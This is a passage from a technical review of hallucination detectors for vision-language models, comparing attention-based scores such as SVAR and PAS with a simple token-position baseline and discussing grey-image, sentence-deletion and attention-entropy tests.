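In October 2026, Chen, Yang and colleagues at Princeton University published the broadest comparison of detectors with word position, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. They tested seven detectors on six models' captions for 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. The detectors included SVAR, which sums attention to the image over a range of layers, and PAS, which sums attention to the text already written. They scored only the first mention of each object, so repetition can't affect the results. Their baseline is the number of tokens from the start of the caption to the object word. The table gives the AUROC.

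| Model | SVAR | PAS | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.832 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.834 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.739 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.797 |

On average, SVAR and PAS score less than two points higher than counting tokens. In both LLaVA models, counting tokens scores higher than SVAR. Dividing the token's position by the caption's length raises the average for counting to 0.805, but that length is known only after the model has finished writing.

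The attention scores lead more clearly in the last three models, where SVAR is 4.0 to 5.4 points ahead of position. The gap is larger in AUPRC, which depends more on the words with the highest scores. In Qwen3-VL-8B, AUPRC is 0.505 for SVAR, 0.372 for position and 0.208 for guessing. Over all six models, the averages are 0.504 for SVAR, 0.487 for PAS and 0.455 for position.

The gap between SVAR and position isn't consistently wider in newer models. SVAR has an AUROC of 0.787 in Qwen3.5-9B, against 0.783 for position, and 0.774 against 0.763 in InternVL3.5-8B. The gap also depends on the dataset. On 5,000 photographs from Objects365, a collection with more object categories, hallucinations in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions no longer reliably come late. Position then scores only 0.568, while SVAR scores 0.715, which is good evidence that SVAR measures more than position in that model. In LLaVA-1.5-13B,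 position still beats SVAR on these photographs, by 0.721 to 0.700.

Tuning also gives SVAR an advantage over the baseline, which counts tokens and requires no tuning. For every model except the two LLaVAs, Chen, Yang and colleagues used 500 labelled photographs to choose the layers that gave the best results. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they chose layers 2 to 21 on MSCOCO and layers 10 to 35 on Objects365. This is a legitimate way to tune a detector because the labelled photographs were separate from the test set. But anyone who uses SVAR on a new kind of picture may need new labels first.

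Simple counts also compete with complex detectors in other studies. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length predicts hallucinations in text-only models about as well as some much more complex scores. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.843 for predicting from response length alone whether an interpretation of a chest X-ray contains a hallucination. Adding the type of question, the model's confidence and one other feature raised this to 0.858. On short, targeted questions, length did no better than guessing. Both studies label whole responses, and a longer response has more places for an error, so their results are only loosely comparable to those for word position.

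### Removing and replacing earlier sentences

A detector can perform as well as the baseline without depending on position, since two different signals can be equally good. So Chen, Yang and colleagues first checked whether the detectors' scores rank words in a similar order to position. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS had rank correlations of at least 0.70 with position. The researchers then changed a word's position and measured the effect on its score.

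The researchers took objects mentioned in the fifth or a later sentence of LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions and deleted all the complete sentences before the one naming the object. This moved the object word near the start without changing the word or the photograph. Deletion also removes what the earlier sentences said, so in a second version they replaced each of those sentences with a bland one of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes most of the content but keeps the word roughly where it was.

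A score that depends only on position would drop after deletion and stay the same after replacement, so the difference between the two changes is the part due to position. For example, if deletion lowers the suspicion score by 1.00 and replacement lowers it by 0.07, position accounts for 93 percent of the drop. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93 percent of the drop for SVAR and 98 percent for PAS. It accounted for less of the drop for GLSim (67 percent) and Contextual Lens (20 percent), which compare the model's vector for the word with its vectors for parts of the image.

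These percentages measure how much an average score changes when the earlier text is deleted. They don't mean that 93 percent of SVAR's ability to find errors comes from position, because words at the same position can still have different scores. Deletion also reduces both the amount of competing text and the distance to the image, so the test can't separate these two effects, either of which would make the score depend on position.

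Attention scores also depended on position in the other models, but the direct effect was smaller in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Unlike attention scores, scores based on the model's own confidence stayed the same or rose in LLaVA-1.5-13B when the earlier sentences were deleted, probably because a word is harder to predict without the text before it.

### Replacing the photograph with a blank image

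To test whether a detector uses the image, Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced each photograph with a plain grey image, kept the caption and its labels, and recomputed the scores. A detector that depends on the image should then do no better than guessing, which for LLaVA-1.5-13B means an AUPRC of about 0.23.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS performed almost as well with the grey image as with the photograph. With the grey image, the two confidence measures fell to chance or below, as did Internal Confidence, which applies the logit lens to the image tokens to measure how strongly any of them indicates the object. GLSim and Contextual Lens were slightly above chance. Although SVAR adds up attention to the image, its success at finding hallucinations in this model therefore barely depends on what the image shows.

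The grey image may still have changed the attention weights. AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so attention could rise or fall at every word without affecting the result, as long as the order stayed the same. The test shows that ranking the words from most to least suspicious was about as useful without the photograph.

LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B gave similar results, but SVAR performed worse with the grey image in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and so did PAS in InternVL2-8B. In those cases, a score can depend on both word position and the image. Sensitivity to the image can vary within a model family, since SVAR depended less on the image in Qwen3.5-9B than in Qwen3-VL-8B.

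The grey image also helps sort hallucinations by whether they depend on the photograph. If the model still predicts "microwave" after the same words without the photograph, the error probably comes from the language prior. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five detectors that use internal states beat the confidence measures on these errors, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On hallucinations that changed with the image, the detectors had no consistent advantage, and confidence beat some of them by up to 0.11. Word position alone also beat confidence on the language-prior errors, so detecting them doesn't always require information about the image.

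### Asking for small objects first

Position predicts hallucinations in ordinary captions partly because of the order in which models describe a picture. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that models tend to name large, obvious objects first and small ones later, and that small objects are harder to recognise. To test whether the detectors rely on this order, the researchers asked the models to start with the smallest and least obvious things and describe the most prominent ones afterward.

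LLaVA-1.5-13B then hallucinated much earlier in its captions, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. Internal Confidence, GLSim and Contextual Lens all did better. The main comparison covers only objects that appear in both the original and the new caption of a photograph, so a different set of objects doesn't explain the drop. SVAR and PAS also lost much of their advantage in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, but less in the other three models.

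Changes other than an unusual prompt can also make errors come earlier. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured each object's relative position, which is its place in the response divided by the response's length. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 MSCOCO photographs. Hallucinations came earlier when the researchers cropped a photograph to about a third of its area. They also came earlier when the prompt already contained two sentences describing the picture and asked for other details, and adding more description moved them earlier still.

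In Zheng and colleagues' account, a model first describes what it can recognise and then invents plausible details to complete the description. They conclude that length itself doesn't cause hallucinations. The model starts inventing details sooner if the photograph is cropped or the prompt has already covered the obvious objects. If they are right, a detector based on word position will miss errors in those situations. A follow-up question about a picture the model has already described closely resembles the experiment with the longer prompt.

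### What attention adds to position

To measure how much information other scores add to word position, Chen, Yang and colleagues trained logistic regressions on captions of 5,000 photographs and tested them on 5,000 others. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone had an AUPRC of 0.51, and adding SVAR and PAS raised it only to 0.53.

| Scores in the classifier, LLaVA-1.5-13B | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
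| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + GLSim and Contextual Lens | 0.61 |
| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| + two confidence measures | 0.71 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, by contrast, SVAR and PAS improved substantially over a baseline that used position alone. These are the same models in which some attention scores responded to the grey image. In both tests, simple attention scores carried little information beyond position in the LLaVA-1.5 models and more in some later ones.

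SVAR and PAS both average over heads, and individual heads appear to carry much more information. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that averaging the heads within each layer made detection worse in every setting it tested. Head-level detectors could also learn position more precisely than an average does, so higher scores on ordinary captions don't establish that they detect anything more than position. Two tests that controlled for position suggest that part of their advantage is independent of it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, where SVAR performs poorly, HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 0.877 on words balanced by position, and Yang, Liu and colleagues' grounding signature persisted among words with similar positions and categories.

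Diffusion models offer another way to separate attention from position because they don't write from left to right. They start with a response made up entirely of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order, so the text competing with the image for attention doesn't grow one token at a time. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined one such model, LaViDa-LLaDA, at three layers and found no meaningful difference in image attention between hallucinated and correct words. The words did differ in the step at which the model settled on them. In one example, it chose the correct word "sofa" at step 19 and the hallucinated words "vase" and "clock" at steps 126 and 127. The similar image attention fits the idea that growing text produces much of the attention gap in ordinary models, although an average over heads in three layers could miss a difference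 in individual heads.

A word's position may also reflect a real change in how the model uses the image. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's predictions with and without the image, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The average divergence fell from 1.36 at the first generated token to 0.42 at the thirteenth. If the model relies less on the image as it writes, this could cause both lower attention to the image and more errors. Comparing only words at the same position would then hide the effect.

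The evidence for such a change is limited. Most of the drop came right after the first token, with the divergence already down to 0.53 by the second, and thirteen tokens cover only the beginning of a typical caption. The version without the image also received the text the model had written so far. As that text comes to describe the picture, the two predictions can grow more alike even though the answer still depends on what the model took from the image earlier.

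If the model really does rely less on the image later in its answer, that matters more for explaining errors than for detecting them. A detector could get the same information by counting tokens. The attention score would still have to help detect errors among tokens at the same position, which it failed to do in Goel and colleagues' study of charts.

### Checks for a new detector

The order below puts the cheapest checks first. The first three need only stored scores and labels.

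1. Compute the AUROC and AUPRC of token position on the same words, both as a plain count and divided by the length of the response. Report the error rate with them. If the detector has settings such as a range of layers, choose them on separate photographs.

2. Compare hallucinated and correct words at similar positions, using first mentions only. One way is to divide the words into narrow bands of position. If band b has n hallucinated and m correct words, the AUROC over pairs from the same band is

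$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{same}}=\frac{\sum_b n_b\,m_b\,\text{AUROC}_b}{\sum_b n_b\,m_b}$$

In the Simpson's paradox example, this gives 0, while the ordinary AUROC is 0.64. Position can still affect the score within wide bands, and narrow bands may contain too few errors. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) shows the second problem in a study of text outputs grouped by length. Its detector scores between 0.955 and 0.980 in the four main groups, but its score for the longest tenth, 0.865 ± 0.080, is based on only 31 cases.

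3. Train one classifier on position and another on position plus the new score, and compare them on new photographs. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole photographs, because words from the same caption aren't independent. If the score adds nothing, counting tokens does the same job for less.

4. Delete the sentences before each object word, then replace them with bland text of the same length, and compare the changes in the score. This requires running the model again on the edited captions.

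5. Replace the photograph with a grey image while keeping the caption and labels. Performance should fall close to guessing. A grey image is unlike most pictures a model has seen, so it is worth repeating the test with an unrelated photograph.

6. Have the model write new responses in which errors come early, for example by asking for small objects first or by including a description in the prompt. Keep the threshold from the original captions, since a user won't have labels for choosing a new one.

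7. Repeat the checks for every model and kind of picture on which the detector will run. SVAR's lead over position in Qwen3-VL-8B was 5.4 points on MSCOCO and 14.7 on Objects365, but only 0.4 on MSCOCO in Qwen3.5-9B.

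## Using where in the image the attention falls

Several hallucination detectors use where the attention falls in the image rather than the total attention to the image, because that total can be the same for real and hallucinated objects. A few attention heads locate a named object almost as well as models trained for that task. When a model writes captions, its attention tends to be more scattered for hallucinated objects than for real ones. When a model answers questions, however, focused attention is a poor sign that the answer is right.

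### Heads that locate a named object

An attention map averaged over all heads is often too noisy to show which object the text refers to. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* that a few individual heads are much more precise. They gave models a photograph and a phrase such as "third from right", and recorded how much the last token of the phrase attended to each image token. They use the term "localisation heads" for the heads that consistently pick out the correct object.

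To find these heads, they used 1,000 pairs of photographs and phrases from RefCOCO, a dataset in which each phrase refers to an object in the photograph. They left out the first two layers and then proceeded in three steps:

1. Average each head's image attention share over the pairs and keep only the heads above a threshold, which was 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most heads fall below it.
2. For each pair, pick the ten remaining heads whose attention is most compact.
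3. Count how often each head is among those ten, and keep the three heads with the highest counts.

None of these steps uses the true location of the object, yet attention from the heads with higher counts overlapped more with the true outlines, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

To locate an object, Kang and colleagues smooth the attention maps of the three heads, add them up, keep the patches with high values and draw a box around them. The box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. By this standard, LLaVA-1.5-7B located 86.5 percent of the objects in RefCOCO's validation set. Shikra-7B, which was trained to write out box coordinates, reached 87.0 percent, and the best earlier method without such training reached 65.0 percent.

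The way of choosing heads matters a great deal, as the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B show.

| How the three heads are chosen | Objects located |
|---|---|
| By amount and compactness, same heads for all photographs | 87.2% |
| By amount and compactness, anew for each photograph | 67.4% |
| By compactness only, same heads for all photographs | 31.3% |
| By amount only, same heads for all photographs | 23.9% |

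Choosing the most compact maps for each photograph lowers accuracy by 20 points, because a head can focus tightly on the wrong thing. A detector that treats any focused map as a good sign has the same weakness. Also, all the phrases refer to objects in the photograph, so the test doesn't show where these heads attend when the object is missing.

### The right region with the wrong answer

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, asked whether models fail on small details because they can't find them. They used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and selected those with a known box around the answer. Some patches attract attention whatever the question is, so they divided each patch's attention by the attention it gets when the instruction is only to describe the image. They then compared the answer's box with other boxes of the same size:

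$$\text{attention ratio}=\frac{\text{relative attention inside the answer's box}}{\text{average over all boxes of that size}}$$

If the answer's box receives attention of 0.30 and the average box receives 0.10, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the answer's box received no more attention than the average box.

The four models in this test, which included LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, usually attended to the right region. The average ratio was well above 1 in most layers of all four, but it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

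Many of the errors seem to come from a lack of detail. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 39.4 percent of the questions whose answer took up less than 0.5 percent of the picture, and 70.0 percent when Zhang and colleagues added an enlarged crop of the area around the answer. For answers that took up at least 5 percent of the picture, the crop raised accuracy only from 50.7 to 57.0 percent.

### Measuring how widely attention spreads

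The usual measure of focus is spatial entropy. It starts by rescaling the attention weights a on the n image tokens so that they sum to one:

$$p_i=\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy H is zero if all the attention falls on one patch, and reaches its maximum, ln n, if all n patches get the same amount. For a focused map with weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, H is 0.14 + 3 × 0.15, or 0.59. For four equal weights, H is ln 4, or 1.39.

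Kang and colleagues use the same name for a different calculation. They mark the patches that receive above-average attention, join those that touch into regions, and compute the entropy over the regions' sizes. The entropy is zero if there is only one region, however large it is. The table compares the two measures for a row of four patches.

| Map | Weights | Entropy over patches | Entropy over regions |
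|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Two neighbouring patches | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Two separate patches | 0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| Spread out | 0.26, 0.24, 0.26, 0.24 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Entropy over patches is the same when attention falls on one large object as when it falls on two unrelated spots. Entropy over regions separates those cases, but it does not separate a nearly even map from one with two strong peaks. Neither measure shows whether the attention is on the right object.

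Spatial entropy has a clear advantage over the total because the rescaling removes the effect of dilution within a single head. A study loses this advantage if it skips the rescaling or averages the heads first.

Averaging also combines two kinds of spread. If P_h is the rescaled map of head h and P̄ is the average over H heads, then

$$\text{entropy}(\bar P)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \text{entropy}(P_h)+\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \text{KL}(P_h\,\|\,\bar P)$$

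The last term, an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much attention differs between heads. Two heads that each attend to a different single patch both have an entropy of zero, but their average has an entropy of 0.69. The average can therefore be scattered even when each head is sharply focused.

### Detectors based on scattered attention

*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares real and hallucinated words in captions of MSCOCO photographs, mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Hallucinated words had significantly higher attention entropy. In a separate analysis, predictions of both kinds of word tended to be less certain when the attention heads differed more in where they attended.

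The paper's entropy formula uses the raw weights without rescaling them, so it depends on the amount of attention as well as its spread. With an image share of 0.4, the focused map above has raw weights of 0.34, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, which give a score of 0.60. An even map with an image share of 0.2 gets the same score.

This flaw probably doesn't explain the result, though. Less attention to the image normally lowers the unscaled entropy, and Li and colleagues found that hallucinated words cluster where image attention is low. The entropy for hallucinated words was still higher, which suggests that the attention was more scattered. But these words also came later in the captions, and the comparison doesn't control for position.

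In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to correct for the size of objects. Attention spread over the many patches a sofa can cover is still attention to one thing, so they use a separate image model to label every patch with a category, add up the attention in each category, and compute the entropy over categories. They divide the entropy by its maximum so that the result runs from 0 to 1.

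Suppose the map with two neighbouring peaks shows a sofa in its first two patches, a wall in the third and a floor in the fourth. Over patches, its entropy is 1.02 out of a possible 1.39, a ratio of 0.73. Over categories, the weights are 0.90 for the sofa and 0.05 each for the wall and floor, and the ratio is 0.36.

For detection, Song and colleagues combine this entropy with the amount of attention M in each head:

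$$R=M\,(1-\text{SAE})$$

SAE is the entropy over categories. The reliability score R is high only if a head attends strongly to the image and concentrates on few categories. A word's score is the average over all heads in the middle layers (layers 11 to 22 in LLaVA-1.5-7B).

On captions of 1,000 MSCOCO photographs, R reached an AUROC of 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.749 for the visual attention ratio alone. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.757 and 0.747. Using location therefore raised AUROC by less than two points over using the amount of attention alone. That is a small gain, given that simply counting tokens beat SVAR by about two points on both models in Chen, Yang and colleagues' comparison.

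Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, report much better results with their Attention Dispersion Score. For each layer, they average the heads and take the tenth of the patches with the most attention. They join these patches into regions and discard very small ones, which are often attention sinks. The score combines the attention m on the remaining regions with the entropy Ĥ of the attention outside the top tenth, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

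$$\text{ADS}=(1-m)\,\hat H$$

With m = 0.15 and Ĥ = 0.80, the score is 0.68. With m = 0.03 and Ĥ = 0.95, it is 0.92, which is more suspicious. Because m is a sum of raw weights, a word with little attention to the image can't have a large m, so the score also depends on the amount of attention.

A classifier trained on the dispersion scores from all layers had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 on captions of MSCOCO photographs. This classifier is hard to compare with SVAR because the study gives two sets of results for SVAR. The last two columns come from networks trained on SVAR's features, the first without the dispersion scores and the second with them.

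| Model | Dispersion alone | SVAR, main comparison | SVAR, second comparison | SVAR plus dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.851 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.879 | 0.891 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.862 | 0.880 |

For Qwen2.5-VL, SVAR's result differs by 20 points between the two comparisons. The second is better for judging what location adds, since it uses the same type of classifier in both columns. In it, the dispersion scores raise the AUROC by 1.3 to 3.9 points, so they add some information, but far less than the main comparison suggests.

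The direction of a location signal can also differ between models. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares each generated word's attention map with the average map of the user's instruction, using 500 MSCOCO photographs. In its examples, attention at a real object's name moved to the object, while attention at a hallucinated object's name mostly kept the instruction's pattern. Over all 500 photographs, however, the difference in Qwen2.5-VL followed the opposite pattern from the other three models. The paper suggests that Qwen2.5-VL's attention may already be well focused while it reads the instruction. A detector based on this comparison would need labelled captions from each model to determine whether a larger or smaller difference indicates hallucination.

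### Attending to the evidence and answering wrongly

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured where models attend when they answer questions about images. They used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people marked the region containing the evidence for each answer. Deeper layers attended much more to the marked patches than to the others, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, the model attended to the right part of the picture but connected the brand name "Logitech" with a "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

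To choose layers, they measured how well attention separates the evidence patches from the others, computing an AUROC for each of about 100 questions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the four best layers averaged 0.92, compared with 0.84 over all layers. In the smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, the best layers averaged 0.80, compared with 0.65 over all layers.

Three studies of LLaVA-1.5-7B picked out layers at about the same depth. Liu and colleagues' four best layers are 14, 15, 17 and 19, Kang and colleagues' two best heads are both in layer 14, and Zhang and colleagues also use layer 14. Because the studies used different tasks and criteria, their agreement is good evidence that these layers link text to places in the image.

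Liu and colleagues then darkened the parts of the picture that these layers attended to least and asked the question again. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points over eight models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, 11.1 points, but its pictures were darkened using attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because extracting its own maps took too much memory. This gain therefore doesn't show that LLaVA-NeXT had found the evidence itself. The Qwen and Gemma models gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, which suggests that they can often answer better when the picture emphasises a region they already attend to.

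### Testing focus against correct answers

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether focused attention is a sign of reliability. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, they studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged attention over the heads and the answer's tokens, rescaled it over the image, and computed its spatial entropy. They also counted how many separate regions the most attended patches formed.

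They correlated both measures with whether the answer was correct, on 3,090 items made up of 1,000 adversarial POPE questions, 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended prompts. The correlation was 0.001 for the number of regions and −0.012 for entropy. The 95 percent confidence interval for entropy runs from −0.047 to 0.024, and even at the lower end, entropy would explain only about 0.2 percent of the variation in correctness. On POPE alone, these measures had an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.505 in each of the three models.

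A trained classifier could extract more information from the same maps. A small neural network given the attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B predicted whether the model's answers on POPE were correct with an AUROC of 0.725. A linear classifier on the hidden state of a single layer reached 0.956. The same kind of hidden-state classifier reached 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma, so the large advantage over attention may not hold for every model.

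There are two reasons to be cautious about the hidden-state result. In the same comparison, a linear classifier on LLaVA's last layer scored only 0.620, although Mann and colleagues recommend that layer as a starting point for monitoring. Also, the attention classifier received maps averaged over heads, which in caption studies discards much of the useful information. A classifier with access to every head might do considerably better than 0.725.

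Mann and colleagues also tested whether the models need the patches they attend to. Masking the 30 percent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They don't report the effect of masking a random 30 percent, so part of the loss could come from removing that much of the image, regardless of which patches were masked. If most of the loss is specific to the high-attention patches, the models rely on the regions they attend to, even though the shape of the attention map doesn't predict whether they will interpret those regions correctly.

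In one of their examples, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention was concentrated on the dog, with an entropy in the lowest 15 percent of cases, but it wrongly answered no. In their review of LLaVA's answers, attention was concentrated on the relevant object in about 15 percent of the errors and scattered in about 22 percent of the correct answers. Those correct answers were mostly to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

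### Why captions and questions give different results

Every object word in a caption is a claim that the object is present. But when the correct answer to a question about an object is "no", there may be nothing in the image to focus on, and this alone can remove the link between focus and correctness. For example, if a model's attention is focused whenever the object is present and scattered whenever it isn't, all its correct "no" answers will come with scattered attention.

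| | Object present, attention focused | Object absent, attention scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 40, correct | 10, wrong |
| Model answers "no" | 10, wrong | 40, correct |

The model gets 40 of 50 answers right when its attention is focused and 40 of 50 when it is scattered, so focus has zero correlation with correctness, even though it perfectly identifies which objects are missing. A caption mentions only objects the model says are present, so it corresponds to the "yes" row, where scattered attention would identify every error. Analysing "yes" and "no" answers separately would show whether this difference explains Mann and colleagues' result on POPE.

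Nguyen and colleagues' test on POPE comes close to such an analysis, because it measures attention at the token "Yes". Their full detector, which also compares the word's vector with those of the patches, reached an AUROC of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, down from 0.88 on captions. They don't report a separate POPE result for dispersion. They measured 0.37 for SVAR, while Wen and colleagues measured 0.70 for the same score, model and benchmark, so the result may depend heavily on which answers are selected.

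Results for ordinary uncertainty differ just as much. Mann and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.502 for the entropy of LLaVA's predictions on adversarial POPE questions, whereas Wen and colleagues found 0.811 for entropy on POPE. The harder questions might explain some of this gap, but it is too large to ignore. The finding that focus is useless on POPE would be more convincing if another group repeated it in a setup where ordinary uncertainty works.

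When answering questions, a model can also make errors that have nothing to do with where it attends. It can attend to the correct sign and misread it, or attend to three players and count four. Caption labels based on CHAIR ignore such errors because the objects are present in the image. Scattered attention could therefore help detect invented objects, but not misread text, wrong colours or wrong counts.

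Token position can also improve a score's results on captions, but not on POPE, where the answer comes first. Li, Song and Nguyen and their colleagues don't compare their scores with token position, so it is unclear how well the scores would work on captions if they were tested only among words at the same position. Rescaling removes dilution within a head, but late words may still have more scattered attention for other reasons, such as naming smaller objects. Song's and Nguyen's scores also include the amount of attention, which brings back some of the dependence on position that a measure of spread alone would avoid.

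## Errors made while the model attends to the image

Models often hallucinate while attending to the image about as much as when they are right. In captions, the later layers give real and hallucinated objects similar amounts of attention. When answering questions, a model can attend to the right object and still describe it wrongly. Too little attention to the image therefore can't explain all hallucinations, although on some tasks it is associated with more errors.

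Many methods for reducing hallucination assume that the model attends too little to the image. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) objects that work on these methods usually doesn't measure this shortage, and treats any drop in hallucination as proof that the shortage was the cause.

### Similar attention for real and hallucinated objects

Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 MSCOCO photographs and recorded its attention in all 32 layers. At object words, attention to the image went through four stages.

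| Layers | Attention at object words |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | High to both image and text |
| 3–19 | Mostly to text |
| 20–27 | Mostly to the image |
| 28–32 | Shifts back to text |

Other words attended little to the image after the first two layers. Wang and colleagues then used CHAIR to label the object words as real or hallucinated, and compared their image attention in layers 20 to 27, where the model seems to look for evidence of the object. They found no systematic difference between the two groups. In the supplement, they extended the comparison to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, each with its own range of layers, and again found no significant difference.

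SVAR, by contrast, is lower for hallucinated objects in the same LLaVA model. It uses layers 5 to 18, where text gets most of the attention, so both results can be true. Word position may also contribute. Zohrabi and colleagues found that hallucinated objects get at least as much image attention as real ones at equal positions, and Wang and colleagues don't control for position.

Other comparisons also disagree. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) averages image attention over all heads and layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and finds no significant drop in 1,000 hallucinated samples compared with 1,000 faithful ones. *AdaIAT* (2026) compares 22,015 real object tokens with 9,473 hallucinated ones and reports that the real ones typically got 1 to 1.5 times as much image attention. Whether a gap appears seems to depend on which layers and words are averaged.

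*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* reports no gap between hallucinated and correct words in how much attention the diffusion model LaViDa-LLaDA gave the image, but the figures are rough. Each of the 718 image tokens received an average weight of 0.0005 from both groups of words. Because that figure has only one significant digit, one true average could be 0.00055 and the other 0.00045, which is 18 percent lower. The attention was also spread about equally for both groups, with entropies of 4.41 and 4.40. The paper cautions that totals over the whole image may be too coarse to reveal a failure of grounding.

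The delay in settling on hallucinated words was more informative. It averaged 22 to 26 of 128 steps in LaViDa-LLaDA and a sister model, and on its own gave AUROCs of 0.699 and 0.667. These models therefore have an internal signal of hallucination that total image attention doesn't capture.

### Checking what the attended patches show

The content of the attended patches might separate real objects from hallucinated ones, even if the amount of attention doesn't. Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image tokens that received the most attention in layers 20 to 27. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the logit lens decoded these tokens into fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When the model hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground, and the logit lens didn't produce a word for a phone.

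Their detector automates this comparison. For each noun with an image attention share above 0.15 in these layers, it finds the three image tokens with the most attention and converts each into its most likely word. It flags the noun if none of the three words is close to it in meaning. For example, it would accept "oven" if one of the words was "stove", but would flag "microwave" if the words were "vent", "cup" and "wall".

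On captions of 500 photographs, 79 percent of the detector's flags were correct, and it found 80 percent of the hallucinated objects. For SVAR, the figures were 65 and 72 percent. The detector's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.79, and SVAR's was 0.68. These scores are hard to judge because Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the words in the test set were hallucinated. If half were, flagging every word would give an F1 of 0.67.

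The detector's results also depend on the number of patches. With one patch instead of three, it finds 85 percent of the hallucinations, but only 59 percent of its flags are correct. With five, 81 percent of its flags are correct, but it finds only 67 percent of the hallucinations, because a larger set of patches is more likely to include one that happens to match.

The method transfers less well to Qwen2-VL-7B, where F1 drops to 0.70. In that model, the logit lens yields meaningful words only in the last one or two layers. Attention sinks can also cause trouble if they are among the most attended image tokens.

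### Misread regions and language priors

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the attended patches caused the hallucinations. They covered those patches in the photograph and had the model write a new caption. If the hallucinated word disappeared, they attributed it to visual uncertainty, meaning the model had misread an unclear region. If the word remained, they attributed it to the language prior. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they attributed about twice as many hallucinations to visual uncertainty as to the language prior.

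In the kitchen example, if the model wrote "microwave" because it misread the cupboard door that has the dark glass panel, covering that door would remove the word from its output. If the word came from the language prior, the model would still write it and attend to some other region.

The examples fit this account. For a hallucinated handbag, the model attended to folds of clothing or small shadows, and the logit lens gave "bottle". For a hallucinated microwave that persisted after the masking, the lens gave "vent", which matched what was there. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to attend somewhere before naming any object, even when the context alone determines the word. If so, attention to the image would be a routine step in these cases, and its strength would show little about the evidence for the word.

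*VOPE* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 tends to give the image less attention when asked to imagine objects than when asked to describe what is there. But when it wrongly names a bowl in a factual description, it attends strongly to another object that it seems to mistake for a bowl.

The two-to-one split is only a rough estimate, because the model writes a whole new caption after the masking. In one example, a hallucinated bicycle disappears, but the new caption is also shorter and leaves out a parked car from the first one. The bicycle might have disappeared for the same reason as the car. Covering random patches of the same size would show how often words disappear just because the model wrote a new caption, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

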